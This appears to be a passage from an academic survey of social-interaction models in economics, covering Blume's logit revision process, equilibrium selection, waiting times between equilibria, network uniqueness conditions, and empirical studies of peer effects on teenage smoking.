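Bisin, Moro and Topa dealt with multiple equilibria in their 2011 study of teenage smoking by using the data to infer which equilibrium each school was in, rather than imposing one selection rule on every school. This is easier in large groups. If a model has equilibria with 9% and 94% smoking, a school of several hundred pupils where 10% smoke is almost certainly in the lower one. A pair of friends who both smoke provides less evidence about selection, because both smoking might be their only equilibrium or one of two.

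They found strong interactions both within whole schools and within smaller networks of friends. In their simulations, these interactions reduced smoking by about 70%. They call this result surprising, but it is less so if pupils also influence one another not to smoke. In the example with h = 0.05, about 54% of people would choose +1 if they ignored one another, but only 9% do so at the lower equilibrium.

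However, the comparison depends on what "without interactions" means. If choices are coded −1 and +1, setting J to zero gives the 54%, which is the share that would choose +1 if people expected an even split. If choices are coded 0 and 1, removing the interaction term makes people behave as if nobody else chose +1, and only about 5% would choose it. Social influence then appears to raise the share from 5% to 9%. Both versions describe the same behaviour at the lower equilibrium, so we cannot tell from choice data alone which comparison is right.

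### Later methods and a single large network

Estimating these models remains difficult. Boucher and Bramoullé (2020), in *Binary Outcomes and Linear Interactions*, argue that methods designed for multiple equilibria often require unrealistic amounts of data and usually cannot allow for many unobserved differences between groups. They propose a linear model, in which the probability of an action changes linearly with other people's choices. This model is much easier to estimate and normally has a single solution, but it requires particular kinds of preference shocks. For example, if the shocks are private and independent, they must be uniformly distributed.

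Boucher and Bramoullé applied the linear model to data on airlines' decisions to enter markets, which Ciliberto and Tamer had analysed in 2009 using bounds under complete information. The original study found that one airline's presence made others less likely to enter, but the linear model's estimates of this effect were generally positive. Boucher and Bramoullé suspect that the earlier method needed more data than was available, since its first step was to estimate 63 functions of 20 variables from 2,742 observations. But the assumptions they needed to separate cause from effect failed a statistical test, so their own estimates do not establish that the influence was positive. The assumptions also failed this test when they reanalysed a study of teenage smoking.

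Graham and Pelican (2023), in *Scenario Sampling for Large Supermodular Games*, extend simulation to games with many players and strategic complementarity, a class that includes Krauth's model.

Most of these methods assume that the researcher observes many separate groups. But pupils have friends in other classes, and a dataset may be one connected network. Leung (2019), in *Inference in Models of Discrete Choice with Social Interactions Using Network Data*, asks how precise an estimate from such a network can be. A thousand people who influence one another provide less information than a thousand unconnected people, and standard errors that ignore this can be much too small. Dividing the network into clusters does not solve the problem if many friendships cross cluster boundaries.

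Leung's solution is to allow for correlation between each person and everyone within a certain number of links, so that each person has their own overlapping cluster. This works if the choices of people far apart in the network are nearly unrelated. Some people's shocks determine their choice whatever their neighbours do. These people help to limit the correlation between distant choices, because influence does not pass through them. With β = 1.5 and h = 0, they make up only about 10% of people when J = 1, so influence could travel a long way. When J = 0.1, they make up 85%. Even with weak influence, distant choices could be related if the whole network settled on one equilibrium together, for instance after a public announcement.

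Leung tested the method on Conley and Udry's data on pineapple farmers in Ghana, who changed their use of inputs in response to their neighbours' unexpectedly good or bad results. The data covered only three villages, too few to treat as independent groups. Measuring distance by links in the network gave standard errors similar to those based on geographical distance.

The farmers were responding to earlier results, and Leung's method also covers models in which people respond to their neighbours' previous choices. These models avoid multiple equilibria because last period's choices are already fixed when people decide. But they require the researcher to know when people make their decisions, and as Nakajima observes, surveys rarely match that timing. If friends influence one another every day but are surveyed once a year, they will have influenced one another many times between observations.

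## Blume's analysis of how a population reaches an equilibrium

Nakajima's method uses a version of a process that Blume introduced to game theory in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction*. The process helps show where a population with several equilibria spends its time, which Brock and Durlauf's equation does not determine.

### Choosing again at random moments

In the logit revision process, each person keeps a choice until an imaginary alarm clock rings. The clock rings once per unit of time on average, and the chance that it rings in the next minute doesn't depend on when it last rang. The clocks run independently, so two people never revise at exactly the same instant. When person i's clock rings, i looks at what others are doing, draws new shocks and chooses +1 with probability

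1/(1 + exp(−2β(h + Σ_j J_ijω_j))).

This is the logit rule with other people's actual choices instead of their expected ones. The rule is myopic because people consider only the immediate payoff and ignore the chance that others will change before they can next revise their own choice. In *Population Games*, Blume (1995) mentions experimentation and changing preferences as possible reasons for the randomness, but gives most weight to limits on rationality that the model does not describe.

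### A single function for everyone's choices

With symmetric influence (J_ij = J_ji), the single function that can replace everyone's separate utilities is

P(ω) = Σ_i hω_i + ½Σ_iΣ_j J_ijω_iω_j.

The factor of ½ corrects for the double sum counting each pair twice. If person i switches from −1 to +1, P changes by 2(h + Σ_j J_ijω_j), which equals i's own gain before shocks. Game theorists call such a function a potential.

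The potential also gives the long-run behaviour of the process. Take two configurations, meaning complete lists of everyone's choices, that differ only in what person i does. Write x for β(h + Σ_j J_ijω_j). Person i moves from −1 to +1 at the rate exp(x)/(exp(x) + exp(−x)) and back at the rate exp(−x)/(exp(x) + exp(−x)). The first rate divided by the second is

exp(2x) = exp(β × the change in P).

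Now suppose that each configuration has a probability proportional to exp(βP(ω)). The configuration with i at +1 is then exp(2x) times as likely as the other, which exactly offsets the difference in rates, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent. This property is detailed balance. Since it holds for every pair of neighbouring configurations, the probabilities stay constant over time. No other distribution has this property in a finite population, because the shocks allow the process to get from any configuration to any other. The invariant distribution is therefore

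Prob(ω) ∝ exp(βP(ω)),

which physicists call a Gibbs distribution.

For two friends with h = 0, J = 1 and β = 1.5, the potential is 1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. Each matching pair of choices is therefore about 20 times (exp(3)) as likely as each mismatched pair, which gives the earlier figure of 47.6% for both friends smoking.

Detailed balance also makes the process reversible. Once the process has run for a long time, someone watching a film of it could not tell whether the film was playing forwards or backwards.

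### Why Gibbs equilibria usually fail to exist

One could also skip the process and look directly for a joint distribution of choices in which each person follows the logit rule given everyone else's choices. Blume and Durlauf call this a Gibbs equilibrium. The distribution just derived is one when the weights are symmetric, but without symmetry there is usually no such equilibrium.

Their example has three people in a line. Each gives a total weight of J to their neighbours, so the two at the ends give J to the person in the middle, who gives J/2 to each of them. Everyone starts at −1, then the person at one end and the person in the middle switch to +1. If the end person switches first, the gains are 2(h − J) and 2h, for a total of 4h − 2J. If the middle person switches first, the gains are 2(h − J) and 2(h + J), for a total of 4h. Both orders start and end with the same choices, so a potential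 would have to rise by the same total in each, which is possible only if J is zero.

When precision also varies between people, the general condition is

β_iJ_ij = β_jJ_ji

for every pair. In the line, it would hold if the middle person had twice the precision of the other two, but there is no reason to expect such a coincidence. People may differ freely in private utility. But if everyone has the same β and each person gives equal weight to all the others, a Gibbs equilibrium requires everyone to have the same J. Blume and Durlauf conclude that the concept is not particularly useful as a notion of equilibrium.

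The revision process still has an invariant distribution in these cases. For the mismatched friends, one of whom wants to match while the other wants to differ, each of the four pairs of choices occurs a quarter of the time when h = 0. If a Gibbs equilibrium existed, the friend who wants to match would agree with the other 95% of the time, but the two agree only half the time. They keep moving round the four pairs in the same direction, so the process would look different in reverse, and detailed balance fails. In a larger group without symmetry, finding the long-run distribution usually requires a computer.

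### The average choice over short periods

The process is easiest to follow when everyone influences everyone else equally, with a weight of J/(I − 1) in a population of I people. During a short interval dt, a fraction dt of the population revises. These people's old choices averaged m, and their new ones average about tanh(β(h + Jm)). The population average therefore changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh(β(h + Jm)) − m.

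Blume and Durlauf state that, over any fixed period, a large enough population will stay as close as one likes to the path given by this equation. The average stops changing when the equation's right side is zero, which happens at Brock and Durlauf's self-consistent equilibria.

With β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, a small deviation from the upper equilibrium halves in about 1.0 units of time, and one from the lower equilibrium halves in about 1.4 units. A small deviation from the tipping point doubles in about 1.5 units. A large population therefore approaches one of the outer equilibria after each person has made a few decisions.

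The words "over any fixed period" matter because the equation contains no randomness. According to the equation, a population at the lower equilibrium stays there forever. But in a real population, enough people will eventually draw shocks that favour +1 at about the same time to carry the average past the tipping point.

### Where a large population spends its time

To find the long-run distribution of the average choice, we need the number of configurations with each mean as well as the potential of each configuration. In a large population, a configuration with mean m has a potential of about I(hm + Jm²/2), and there are roughly exp(I × H(m)) of them, where H(m) is the entropy from the planner's problem. The probability of a mean near m is therefore roughly proportional to exp(I × r(m)), with

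r(m) = β(hm + Jm²/2) + H(m).

The slope of r is β(h + Jm) − artanh(m), which is zero exactly where m = tanh(β(h + Jm)). The stable equilibria are the local maxima of r, and the tipping point is the local minimum between them. The values in the example are as follows.

| Mean choice m | Share choosing +1 | r(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.886 | 94% | 0.874 |
| −0.152 | 42% | 0.687 |
| −0.819 | 9% | 0.745 |

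Population size multiplies any difference in r, so as the population grows, the invariant distribution concentrates where r is highest. Blume and Durlauf show this in the 2003 published version of their paper. In the example, r is highest at m = 0.886. Entropy and the term in m² are the same for m and −m, so r(m) − r(−m) = 2βhm. In the long run, a large population is therefore most likely to be near the equilibrium with the same sign as h, however small h is.

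The most likely single configuration is the one where everyone chooses +1, since it has the highest potential. Its r is 0.825. Each configuration in which 6% choose −1 is less likely, but there are so many more of these that the population spends most of its time among them.

With 50 people, the difference between the peaks is already large. The population spends about 99.8% of its time above the tipping point.

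### How long is the long run?

To leave the lower equilibrium, the population has to pass through the valley at −0.152, where r is 0.058 lower than at the equilibrium. The waiting time therefore contains the factor exp(0.058 × I), which is about 18 for 50 people and 10¹⁰ for 400. The full waiting time is a little over 20 times this factor, because the population may hover near the tipping point or fall back. The table gives the average time to go from the lower equilibrium to the upper one.

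| Population | Decisions per person | If everyone decides once a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 410 | just over a year |
| 100 | 7,000 | 19 years |
| 200 | 2.3 million | 6,000 years |
| 400 | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 650 million years |

A department of 50 might therefore abandon an unpopular habit by chance, but a school of 400 almost certainly won't. Returning to the habit is much harder, because r falls by 0.186 between the upper equilibrium and the tipping point. Even with 50 people, the return takes more than 200,000 decisions per person.

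With a weaker incentive, the population also takes longer to reach the equilibrium for the first time. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution to discrete choice with social interactions* calculates a relaxation time, which measures the slowest part of the approach to the invariant distribution. The relaxation time is about 1,289 units of time for 50 agents with the same βJ as in the example and a third of the βh.

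A small subsidy that doubles h from 0.05 to 0.10 hardly moves the lower equilibrium, but it reduces the drop in r from 0.058 to 0.016. For a population of 400, the average wait falls from 2.4 × 10¹¹ decisions per person to about 17,500, or from 650 million years to 48 if everyone decides daily. A 48-year wait is still too long for most policies, but with 100 people the subsidy would usually work within months.

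Blume defends the long-run analysis on statistical grounds. If a process has settled into its invariant distribution, an observation at a random moment is a draw from that distribution. With little noise, a researcher should therefore expect to find the equilibrium selected in the long run. However, the argument assumes that the process has already settled, which is doubtful for large groups because the waiting times are long.

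The assumption can badly distort estimates. Suppose a school of 400 pupils has the parameters of the example and is at the lower equilibrium. Under the invariant distribution, the probability of this is about 1 in 10²². A researcher who used that distribution as the likelihood would reject the true parameters and probably conclude that pupils privately disliked +1. A researcher who used only the self-consistent equation would avoid this error, because the lower equilibrium, −0.819, is one of its solutions.

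For a large group, then, the starting point and events that affect the whole group at once, such as a campaign or a change in the rules, matter more than the invariant distribution. The group's membership will have changed many times before chance alone could move it from one equilibrium to another.

### What the process maximises

Dividing r(m) by β gives

hm + Jm²/2 + H(m)/β,

which is what the planner maximises under the conformity effect, apart from a constant. In the long run, the revision process therefore spends most of its time at the average choice that this planner would pick, although nobody in the population is trying to improve the general welfare.

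The potential measures only the gain to the person who switches. Under the conformity effect, this equals the total gain, because the effects on everyone else cancel. Under proportional spillovers they do not cancel, and the process does not favour that planner's mean of 0.996.

This gap could close if people cared about one another's payoffs as much as their own. *Non-equilibrium time-dependent solution* finds that such altruism has the effect of doubling J, so the planner's choice is then favoured in the long run under proportional spillovers. But altruism makes a bad equilibrium harder to leave. With J = 2 in the example, the factor in the waiting time for 50 people rises from 18 to about 10¹⁶. When most people choose −1, an altruist sees that switching alone would hurt the majority, so is even less willing to start a change that would eventually benefit most people.

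### Neighbours on a lattice

Blume's original model places people on a lattice, a regular grid on which each person responds only to their neighbours. The Gibbs distribution also holds on any finite network with symmetric weights, since its derivation did not depend on who influences whom. As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the configuration with the highest potential. If J is positive for all neighbours and h is positive, everyone chooses +1 in that configuration, whatever the shape of the network.

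An infinite lattice can have more than one invariant distribution, because a chance event in one place can't change everyone's choice at once. One of the conditions for a unique distribution in *Infinite Volume Measures*, due to Roland Dobrushin, requires each person's choice to depend only weakly on others' choices. On a square grid where each of four neighbours has weight J/4, one neighbour's switch can change a person's probability of choosing +1 by at most tanh(βJ/4). Dobrushin's condition holds if four times this amount is below 1, which happens when βJ is below about 1.02.

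The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Results for the Ising model show that the invariant distribution on this grid is unique at every β if h is not zero. If h is zero, it is unique until βJ reaches about 1.76. Above that value, there is one invariant distribution with a majority for +1 and another with a majority for −1, and a population that starts in either one stays in it. At βJ = 1.5 and h = 0, the grid has a single invariant distribution, although Brock and Durlauf's equation has three solutions.

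The contrast is sharper on a circle where each person has two neighbours with weight J/2. If people respond to expected choices, Blume and Durlauf's equations for the circle have the familiar three solutions, in which 94%, 42% and 9% of people choose +1. If people revise in response to actual choices, the standard formula for a one-dimensional Ising model gives a single long-run average choice of 0.32, so about 66% choose +1. Clusters of each action keep forming and dissolving, because someone with one neighbour at +1 and one at −1 feels no net social pressure.

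Interaction between neighbours can also produce coordination without noise. In *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, which he first drafted in 1993, Blume removes the shocks, so the only randomness left is the order in which people revise their choices. If everyone influenced everyone else, a population below the tipping point would go to −1 and stay there. On a square grid, the result depends on how attractive +1 is.

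Suppose first that h is more than half of J, so that one neighbour at +1 out of four is enough to make +1 the better choice. Two adjacent people who start at +1 will never switch, because each has a neighbour at +1. Their other neighbours switch to +1 when their clocks ring, and the choice spreads until everyone on a finite grid has made it. Even if only one person starts at +1, there is a four-in-five chance that everyone ends up at +1, because +1 dies out only if that person's clock rings before any of the four neighbours' clocks.

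With h = 0.05 and J = 1, a person needs at least two neighbours at +1 to choose +1. A block of +1 with a straight edge therefore stops growing, because anyone just outside the edge has only one neighbour in the block. A little noise restarts the growth. If one person beside the edge switches to +1 by chance, the people on either side in the same row then have two neighbours at +1, and the whole row can fill in.

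When everyone responds to the overall average, a large part of the population has to deviate at the same time before the population moves to another equilibrium. On a lattice with weak noise, a sufficiently large cluster is enough, and a bigger population has more places where one can form. The 650-million-year wait in the example therefore depends heavily on the assumption that everyone responds to the whole population.

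### Risk dominance

As noise vanishes, the logit process selects the risk-dominant action, which has the same sign as h, even if another equilibrium would give everyone more. In the stag hunt, a population that revises this way ends up hunting hare, and each member gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if everyone hunted stag. This happens because the potential does not include the level term that makes joint stag hunting better.

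Blume (1995) studies players who correctly foresee how others will revise their choices. If they are patient enough and noise is small enough, they choose the risk-dominant action at every opportunity, whatever others are currently doing. Patient hunters therefore choose hare rather than accept a loss now to bring about the better convention, so myopia does not explain why the population settles on hare. Patience removes the long wait at the stag equilibrium before the population moves to hare.

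The outcome also depends on how people meet. In the usual model, people respond to the average of the whole population. *Population Games* also describes a version in which each person has one partner at a time, earns a continuous payoff from that match and responds only to that partner. Both conventions then persist as noise vanishes, so risk dominance no longer determines which one prevails.

### Logit noise and constant mistakes

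Two other influential papers from 1993, by Kandori, Mailath and Rob and by Young, use a different model of noise. People choose the best action with probability 1 − ε and make a mistake with probability ε, however much utility they lose by it. Under the logit rule, people are less likely to make a mistake the more utility they would lose.

When people make mistakes with a constant probability ε, the outcome depends on how many must err to move the population from one equilibrium to the other. In the example, +1 is the better action once at least 47.5% of others choose it. If everyone starts at −1, about 47.5% of the population must therefore switch by mistake before the rest have reason to follow, while moving from +1 to −1 takes mistakes by about 52.5%. As ε falls, moves from +1 to −1 become far rarer than moves in the other direction, so the population spends nearly all its time at +1,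 as it does under the logit rule.

Blume (1994), in *How Noise Matters*, explains this agreement. He considers rules in which the log odds of choosing +1 are β times an increasing function g of the gain d from choosing +1. For the logit rule, g(d) is d itself, while for constant mistakes it depends only on the sign of d. Both functions are skew-symmetric, meaning that g(−d) = −g(d), so a given advantage has the same effect whichever action has it.

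One can compare the two extremes by adding up the log odds as the population moves, one person at a time, from everyone at −1 to everyone at +1. In the example, the gain from +1 rises in equal steps from −1.9 to 2.1. Under any skew-symmetric rule, the steps with gains between −1.9 and 0 cancel those between 0 and 1.9. Only the gains between 1.9 and 2.1 remain, and they favour +1. The argument works for any linear gain, so in a large population every skew-symmetric rule selects the risk-dominant action. It also works if different people follow different skew-symmetric rules.

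Blume shows that if g is not skew-symmetric, it selects the other action in some coordination game. *Population Games* gives an example based on work by Bergin and Lipman. Suppose people leave +1 by mistake with probability ε when it is the better action, but leave −1 with probability only ε² when that is better. Each mistake towards +1 is then as unlikely as two mistakes towards −1, so +1 survives in the long run only if its cut-off is below one-third. The cut-off in the example is 47.5%, so the population ends up at −1.

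A bounded bias does not change the selection. If one kind of mistake is always ten times as likely as the other, for example, that factor of ten becomes negligible compared with the effect of ε. For random utility models, Blume similarly requires that very large shocks in one direction not become infinitely more likely than those in the other. Symmetrically distributed shocks always satisfy this condition.

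### When the type of noise changes the result

The two kinds of noise can give different results when social influence is not linear. In one of Blume's examples, the gain from joining a network is −A + (A + B)x², where x is the share who have already joined. If A = 1 and B = 2.5, the gain rises from −1 when nobody has joined to 2.5 when everyone has, and joining becomes worthwhile when x reaches about 0.53.

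Under constant mistakes, the process selects staying out, because more than half the population would have to join by mistake, while fewer than half would have to leave by mistake. The logit process also depends on the size of the gains. The average gain over all values of x is −1 + 3.5/3, or about 0.17, so the logit process selects joining. In Blume's general formula, the two rules select different equilibria whenever B lies between 2A and 3A.

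Constant mistakes and the logit rule can also give different results in small groups and networks. In a group of four people who all influence one another equally, with h = 0.05 and J = 1, each person wants to follow the majority of the other three. Two mistakes are enough to tip the group from either extreme towards the other. With constant mistakes, the group therefore spends half its time at each extreme, however small ε is, because the slight private preference for +1 never changes anyone's best choice. Under the logit rule, this preference means that mistakes towards +1 lose slightly less utility and are therefore more likely, so the group spends almost all its time at +1 as β grows. Blume constructs larger networks with the same problem, so the kind of noise needs more attention when people respond to neighbours.

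### Less noise or more people

Blume's selection results usually hold the population size I fixed and let noise vanish as β grows. Blume and Durlauf's result for large populations holds β fixed and lets I grow. In the linear model, both limits favour the side with the same sign as h. In the first limit, the population spends nearly all its time with everyone at +1. In the second, with β = 1.5, the share choosing +1 settles around 94%, because a fixed share of people keep drawing strong shocks towards −1.

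With non-linear influence, the large-population and vanishing-noise limits can favour different equilibria. In the network example with A = 1 and B = 2.5, if people follow the logit rule with β = 1.25, there are stable equilibria with about 30% and 92% joining. The sum of entropy and β times the potential is 0.275 at the first and 0.264 at the second, so a large population spends most of its time near the first. As noise vanishes, the effect of entropy disappears, and the same process selects universal joining. A result about vanishing noise may therefore be a poor guide to a large population whose members still choose quite unpredictably.

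Less noise also means a longer wait. For 50 people in the original example, doubling β from 1.5 to 3 raises the factor in the waiting time from 18 to about 3 × 10¹⁴. In Blume's calculations for constant mistakes, with 25 people and a cut-off of 40%, moving from the other extreme to the risk-dominant one takes about a million decisions per person when ε is 10%, and about 10¹⁵ when it is 1%.

Blume points out that frequent mistakes can also cause long waits. In the same population of 25, moving from one extreme to the other takes about as long when every choice is random as when ε is 10%, because random choices rarely bring everyone to the same action. The wait is shortest somewhere between these two cases, where people make enough mistakes to leave one equilibrium but respond well enough to reach the other.

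Noise may fade over time, for example as people learn. Blume notes that his 1993 results still hold if the noise fades slowly enough. If it fades too quickly, the population can stop making mistakes before it has left the equilibrium where it started.

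## Networks, unequal agents and negative influence

In Brock and Durlauf's model, as on Blume's lattice, a person's neighbours can take the place of the whole population. Each agent i then has their own mean choice m_i, and there is one equilibrium equation for each person:

m_i = tanh(β(h_i + Σ_j J_ijm_j)).

The weight J_ij is zero if j has no influence on i, and negative if i wants to differ from j. Private utility h_i can also vary across agents. A school of 500 pupils has 500 equations, one for each pupil, which must all hold at once. They always have at least one solution, by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

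### When there is only one equilibrium

Suppose that there were two equilibria, and let d_i be the distance between agent i's mean in the first and in the second. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so

d_i ≤ β Σ_j |J_ij|d_j.

Each person's distance is at most a weighted sum of other people's distances. The same inequality applies to each d_j on the right, so one can substitute it repeatedly, multiplying each time by β and the matrix of |J_ij|. Each multiplication by this matrix eventually scales a list of positive numbers by the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. If βλ is below 1, the bound therefore shrinks to zero and the two equilibria must be the same. By the same reasoning, people who start with any expectations and keep updating them will end up at this equilibrium.

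The condition βλ < 1 is sufficient for a single equilibrium but not necessary, because it does not depend on private utility or the signs of the weights. With strong private preferences, there can be a single equilibrium even when βλ is well above 1. If nobody has a private preference, all influence is positive and the network is connected, then 1 is the exact threshold. When βλ exceeds 1, an even split becomes unstable and equilibria appear on either side of it.

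Influence that never returns to its source cannot create multiple equilibria, however strong it is. If managers influence supervisors and supervisors influence workers, but nobody influences anyone above them, multiplying the influence matrix by itself a few times gives a matrix of zeros, so λ is zero. Volpe proves that such hierarchies have a unique, stable equilibrium for a wide class of shocks, not only logistic ones.

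### Averaging and adding up

Suppose first that people respond to the average of their neighbours' expected choices. An agent with n neighbours gives each of them a weight of J/n, so each agent's weights add up to J. The largest eigenvalue is therefore J whatever the shape of the network, and the condition is the familiar βJ < 1.

If people respond to the sum instead, each neighbour has a weight of J, and the shape of the network matters. The table gives the value that βJ must stay below.

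| Network | Responding to the average | Responding to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two friends | 1 | 1 |
| A circle of people with two neighbours each | 1 | 1/2 |
| A hub with nine contacts | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ten people who all know one another | 1 | 1/9 |

In the third network, the contacts are linked only to the hub. A small change in the hub's mean changes each contact's mean by up to βJ times as much. The hub responds to all nine contacts, so after two rounds its mean changes by up to 9(βJ)² times the original change. This is less than the original change only if βJ is below 1/3.

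With βJ = 0.5 and no private preferences, the only equilibrium when people respond to the average is an even split. When they respond to the sum, there is also an equilibrium where the hub chooses +1 with probability 98% and each contact does so with probability 72%, and another with the actions reversed. A simpler test, which Volpe also uses, adds up the absolute weights on each agent and requires every total to be small enough. For the hub this means βJ < 1/9, which is much stricter than necessary because it assumes everyone is as well connected as the hub.

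Choosing between averages and sums means making an assumption about how social pressure varies with the number of friends. With averages, a teenager with nine friends feels no more pressure than a teenager with one. With sums, each friend's influence stays the same however many friends a person has, so popular people face more pressure.

Even when people respond to the average of their neighbours' choices, the shape of the network matters once βJ is above 1. If everyone has the same h, the solutions of Brock and Durlauf's original equation are still equilibria on any network, because neighbours who all have a mean of m also average m. But there may be other equilibria. Suppose two school classes have β = 1.5, J = 1 and h = 0.05, and pupils give 95% of the weight to their own class and 5% to the other. In one stable equilibrium, 92% of one class and 16% of the other choose +1. If the weight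 on the other class rises to 10%, both classes have the same share choosing +1 in every stable equilibrium. Starting from 94% and 9%, the share in the second class rises until both reach 94%. A few more friendships between classes can therefore have a much larger effect than a modest subsidy.

In *Topologies of social interactions*, Ioannides (2006) extended Brock and Durlauf's model to arbitrary networks and examined the star, the wheel and the path in detail. He considered agents who respond to expected choices and agents who know their neighbours' actual choices. He found that adjustment near an equilibrium depends on the eigenvalues of the network and on how steeply people respond. Suppose an even number of people are arranged in a circle, and everyone expects last round's choices to continue. If their mean choices start alternately slightly above and slightly below equilibrium, each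 person responds to neighbours who deviate in the opposite direction. The deviations therefore switch sign each round, and they shrink only if the response is weak enough.

### Differences in private utility

Brock and Durlauf also allow private utility to vary when everyone responds to the same population average. Each value of h gives its own probability of choosing +1, and the equilibrium mean is the average over the population:

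m = ∫ tanh(β(h + Jm)) dF(h),

where F is the distribution of h. The slope of the response curve is now an average too. People with strong private preferences respond little to a change in m, so they flatten the curve.

For example, β and J could stay at 1.5 and 1 while half the population has h = 0.55 and the other half has h = −0.45. The average h is still 0.05, but there is now only one equilibrium, rather than the three that exist when everyone has h = 0.05, because the slope of the response curve never exceeds about 0.92. In this equilibrium, 74% of the population choose +1, with a probability of 96% in the first half and 52% in the second.

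The number of equilibria depends on how many people are close to indifferent at the same value of m, so a spread of private utility does not always reduce it. The earlier example in which everyone had a strong private push towards one action or the other had five equilibria.

The outcome also depends on who responds to whom. If each half of the population in the example responds only to its own members, 99% of the first half and 1% of the second choose +1. The overall share falls from 74% to 50%, although nobody's private utility has changed. The integral equation does not capture this effect because it contains the distribution of h but not the network.

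### Local influence in very large populations

Several theorems establish when there is only one equilibrium under local influence, mostly for actions that vary continuously. Özgür (2010), in *Local Interactions*, surveys them and describes a condition from Edward Glaeser and José Scheinkman called moderate social influence. There is at most one equilibrium if a change in a person's own action affects their marginal utility more than an equal change in their reference group's average action does.

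The condition has a simple counterpart in the binary model. Imagine that an agent could choose the mean m_i directly, to maximise

(h_i + Σ_j J_ijm_j)m_i + H(m_i)/β,

where H is the entropy from the planner's problem. The best choice is exactly the logit mean. Marginal utility falls at a rate of at least 1/β as m_i rises, and if the agent responds to an average with strength J, it rises by J per unit of that average. Moderate social influence therefore holds if J is less than 1/β, which is again βJ < 1.

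In *Rational expectations equilibria of economies with local interactions*, Bisin, Horst and Özgür (2006) model an infinite line of agents, each of whom responds only to the next one. The influence is one-sided, as when younger pupils look up to older ones. They prove that there is a unique symmetric equilibrium, one in which everyone follows the same rule, as long as influence is moderate on average. A few agents may be very easily influenced, because a disturbance that passes through them tends to fade among the others. They note that the condition rules out economies in which it is always best to match one's neighbour and coordination creates several equilibria.

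Under a stronger condition, they also show that the effect of other people's characteristics fades geometrically with distance along the line. The network equations behave the same way. If people respond to their neighbours' average with β = 0.5 and J = 1, raising h by 0.1 for everyone at least five links away from a person changes that person's probability of choosing +1 by less than 0.2 percentage points. A survey of friends and friends of friends would miss little in such a network but could miss a lot in one close to the threshold.

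An infinite population raises a further problem when people also care about the overall average, because that average may not exist. If the first person in a line chooses +1, the next ten choose −1, the next hundred choose +1 and so on, the running average never settles. Horst and Scheinkman (2006), in *Equilibria in systems of social interactions*, deal with this by assuming that interactions and tastes follow the same statistical pattern everywhere. As Özgür explains, they first fix everyone's belief about the overall distribution of choices and find the equilibrium between neighbours, then look for a belief that matches the resulting choices. An equilibrium exists if the local responses add up to less than 1, and it is unique if the total is still below 1 when the response to the overall distribution is included. A binary model with strength J_1 for the neighbours' average and J_2 for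 the population average would satisfy the uniqueness condition when β(J_1 + J_2) < 1.

Real populations are finite, so a result about infinite ones is useful only if it holds approximately for large groups. Horst and Scheinkman (2009), in *A limit theorem for systems of social interactions*, prove that when influence is not too strong, individual actions and average behaviour converge to those in the unique equilibrium of the infinite system as the number of agents grows. None of these theorems covers strong influence, where a population may settle in one of several equilibria.

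### Teenage smoking in a network of friends

In Brock and Durlauf's group model, every pupil has the same expectation of the others. But a pupil might expect friends whose parents smoke to be more likely to smoke than other friends. Lee, Li and Lin (2014), in *Binary choice models with social network under heterogeneous rational expectations*, allowed for this with a network model in which expectations depend on each peer's characteristics and are correct in equilibrium. They established conditions for a unique equilibrium and applied the model to adolescent smoking.

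Lee and colleagues found that one number distinguishes the equilibria in a complete network, where everyone influences everyone else, even though people differ. In the simplest case, everyone puts the same positive weight on each of the others. Each person's equation then has a single solution once the sum of all the means is known, as in the argument for a common mean. A researcher can therefore find all the equilibria in a class of 30 by searching over one sum instead of 30 means. This shortcut does not work in a general network, where each person responds to a different group.

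Lee and colleagues found significant effects of peers' expected smoking on pupils' own smoking, and significant contextual effects, which are effects of peers' characteristics. Both remained after controlling for differences between schools and between grades within a school. By contrast, Soetevent and Kooreman's evidence of peer influence on smoking largely disappeared when they controlled for schools. Friends may influence smoking more than classmates in general do, although friends also resemble each other in ways that school controls cannot account for.

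Yang and Lee (2017), in *Social interactions under incomplete information with heterogeneous expectations*, let people have different private information about others, and therefore different expectations. They proved that a unique equilibrium exists under their conditions, and found that estimates are biased if a researcher wrongly assumes that everyone has the same expectations.

The strength of influence may also vary between schools. In *Social Interactions Models with Latent Structures*, Lin, Shi and Zheng (2026) studied risky behaviour among American students with a model in which each student responds to the average expected choice of their friends. They used the data to group similar schools, rather than choosing the groups in advance, and found two clusters. Peer effects were statistically significant in only one. A single estimate for all schools could therefore suggest moderate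 influence everywhere when it is concentrated in some of them.

Their model codes choices as 0 and 1 and sets friends' average choice to zero for students with no friends, so it assumes that these students behave like those whose friends all abstain. If choices were coded −1 and +1, an average of zero would mean evenly divided friends. The coding therefore affects what the model predicts for isolated students, unless it includes a separate term for having no friends.

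### Types that repel themselves or each other

Nearly all this work assumes that people want to do what others do. Volpe groups agents into types, such as boys and girls or workers and managers, and lets each type respond to every other positively or negatively, with any strength. J_kl now measures how type k responds to the average choice of type l, and these numbers form the interaction matrix. The equilibrium equations have the same form as before, with one mean for each type.

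To test whether an equilibrium is stable, Volpe multiplies each row of the interaction matrix by that type's responsiveness, which is larger when more of its members are close to indifferent. With logistic shocks and choices coded −1 and +1, the entries of the resulting matrix are β(1 − m_k²)J_kl. Small deviations die out if all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, and the equilibrium is unstable if any is above 1.

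When all influence is positive, an unstable equilibrium is a tipping point with a stable equilibrium on either side, but this need not be true when some influence is negative. Suppose there is one type, whose members want to differ from one another, such as drivers who choose between two roads and avoid the crowded one. With β = 1.5, J = −1 and h = 0.05, the only equilibrium has 51.5% choosing +1, and the slope of the response curve there is −1.5. If 55% choose +1 in one round and everyone expects each round to repeat the last, 46% choose it in the next round, then 59%, then 40%. The swings grow until the share alternates between 94% and 8%.

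Volpe's conclusion that such agents never settle on a choice depends on everyone reacting at once to the last round. If only a fraction φ of drivers reconsider each day, a small deviation from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − 2.5φ each day, so it dies out if φ is below 0.8. In Blume's revision process, where people reconsider one at a time, the average of a large population settles at this equilibrium however strongly they want to differ. The tipping points under positive influence do not depend on timing in this way, because gradual revision slows the movement away from them but never reverses it.

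Two types of people can also keep switching in response to each other, as the mismatched friends did. If followers copy trendsetters and trendsetters avoid whatever followers wear, strong enough influence makes the only equilibrium unstable, again provided that everyone reacts at once.

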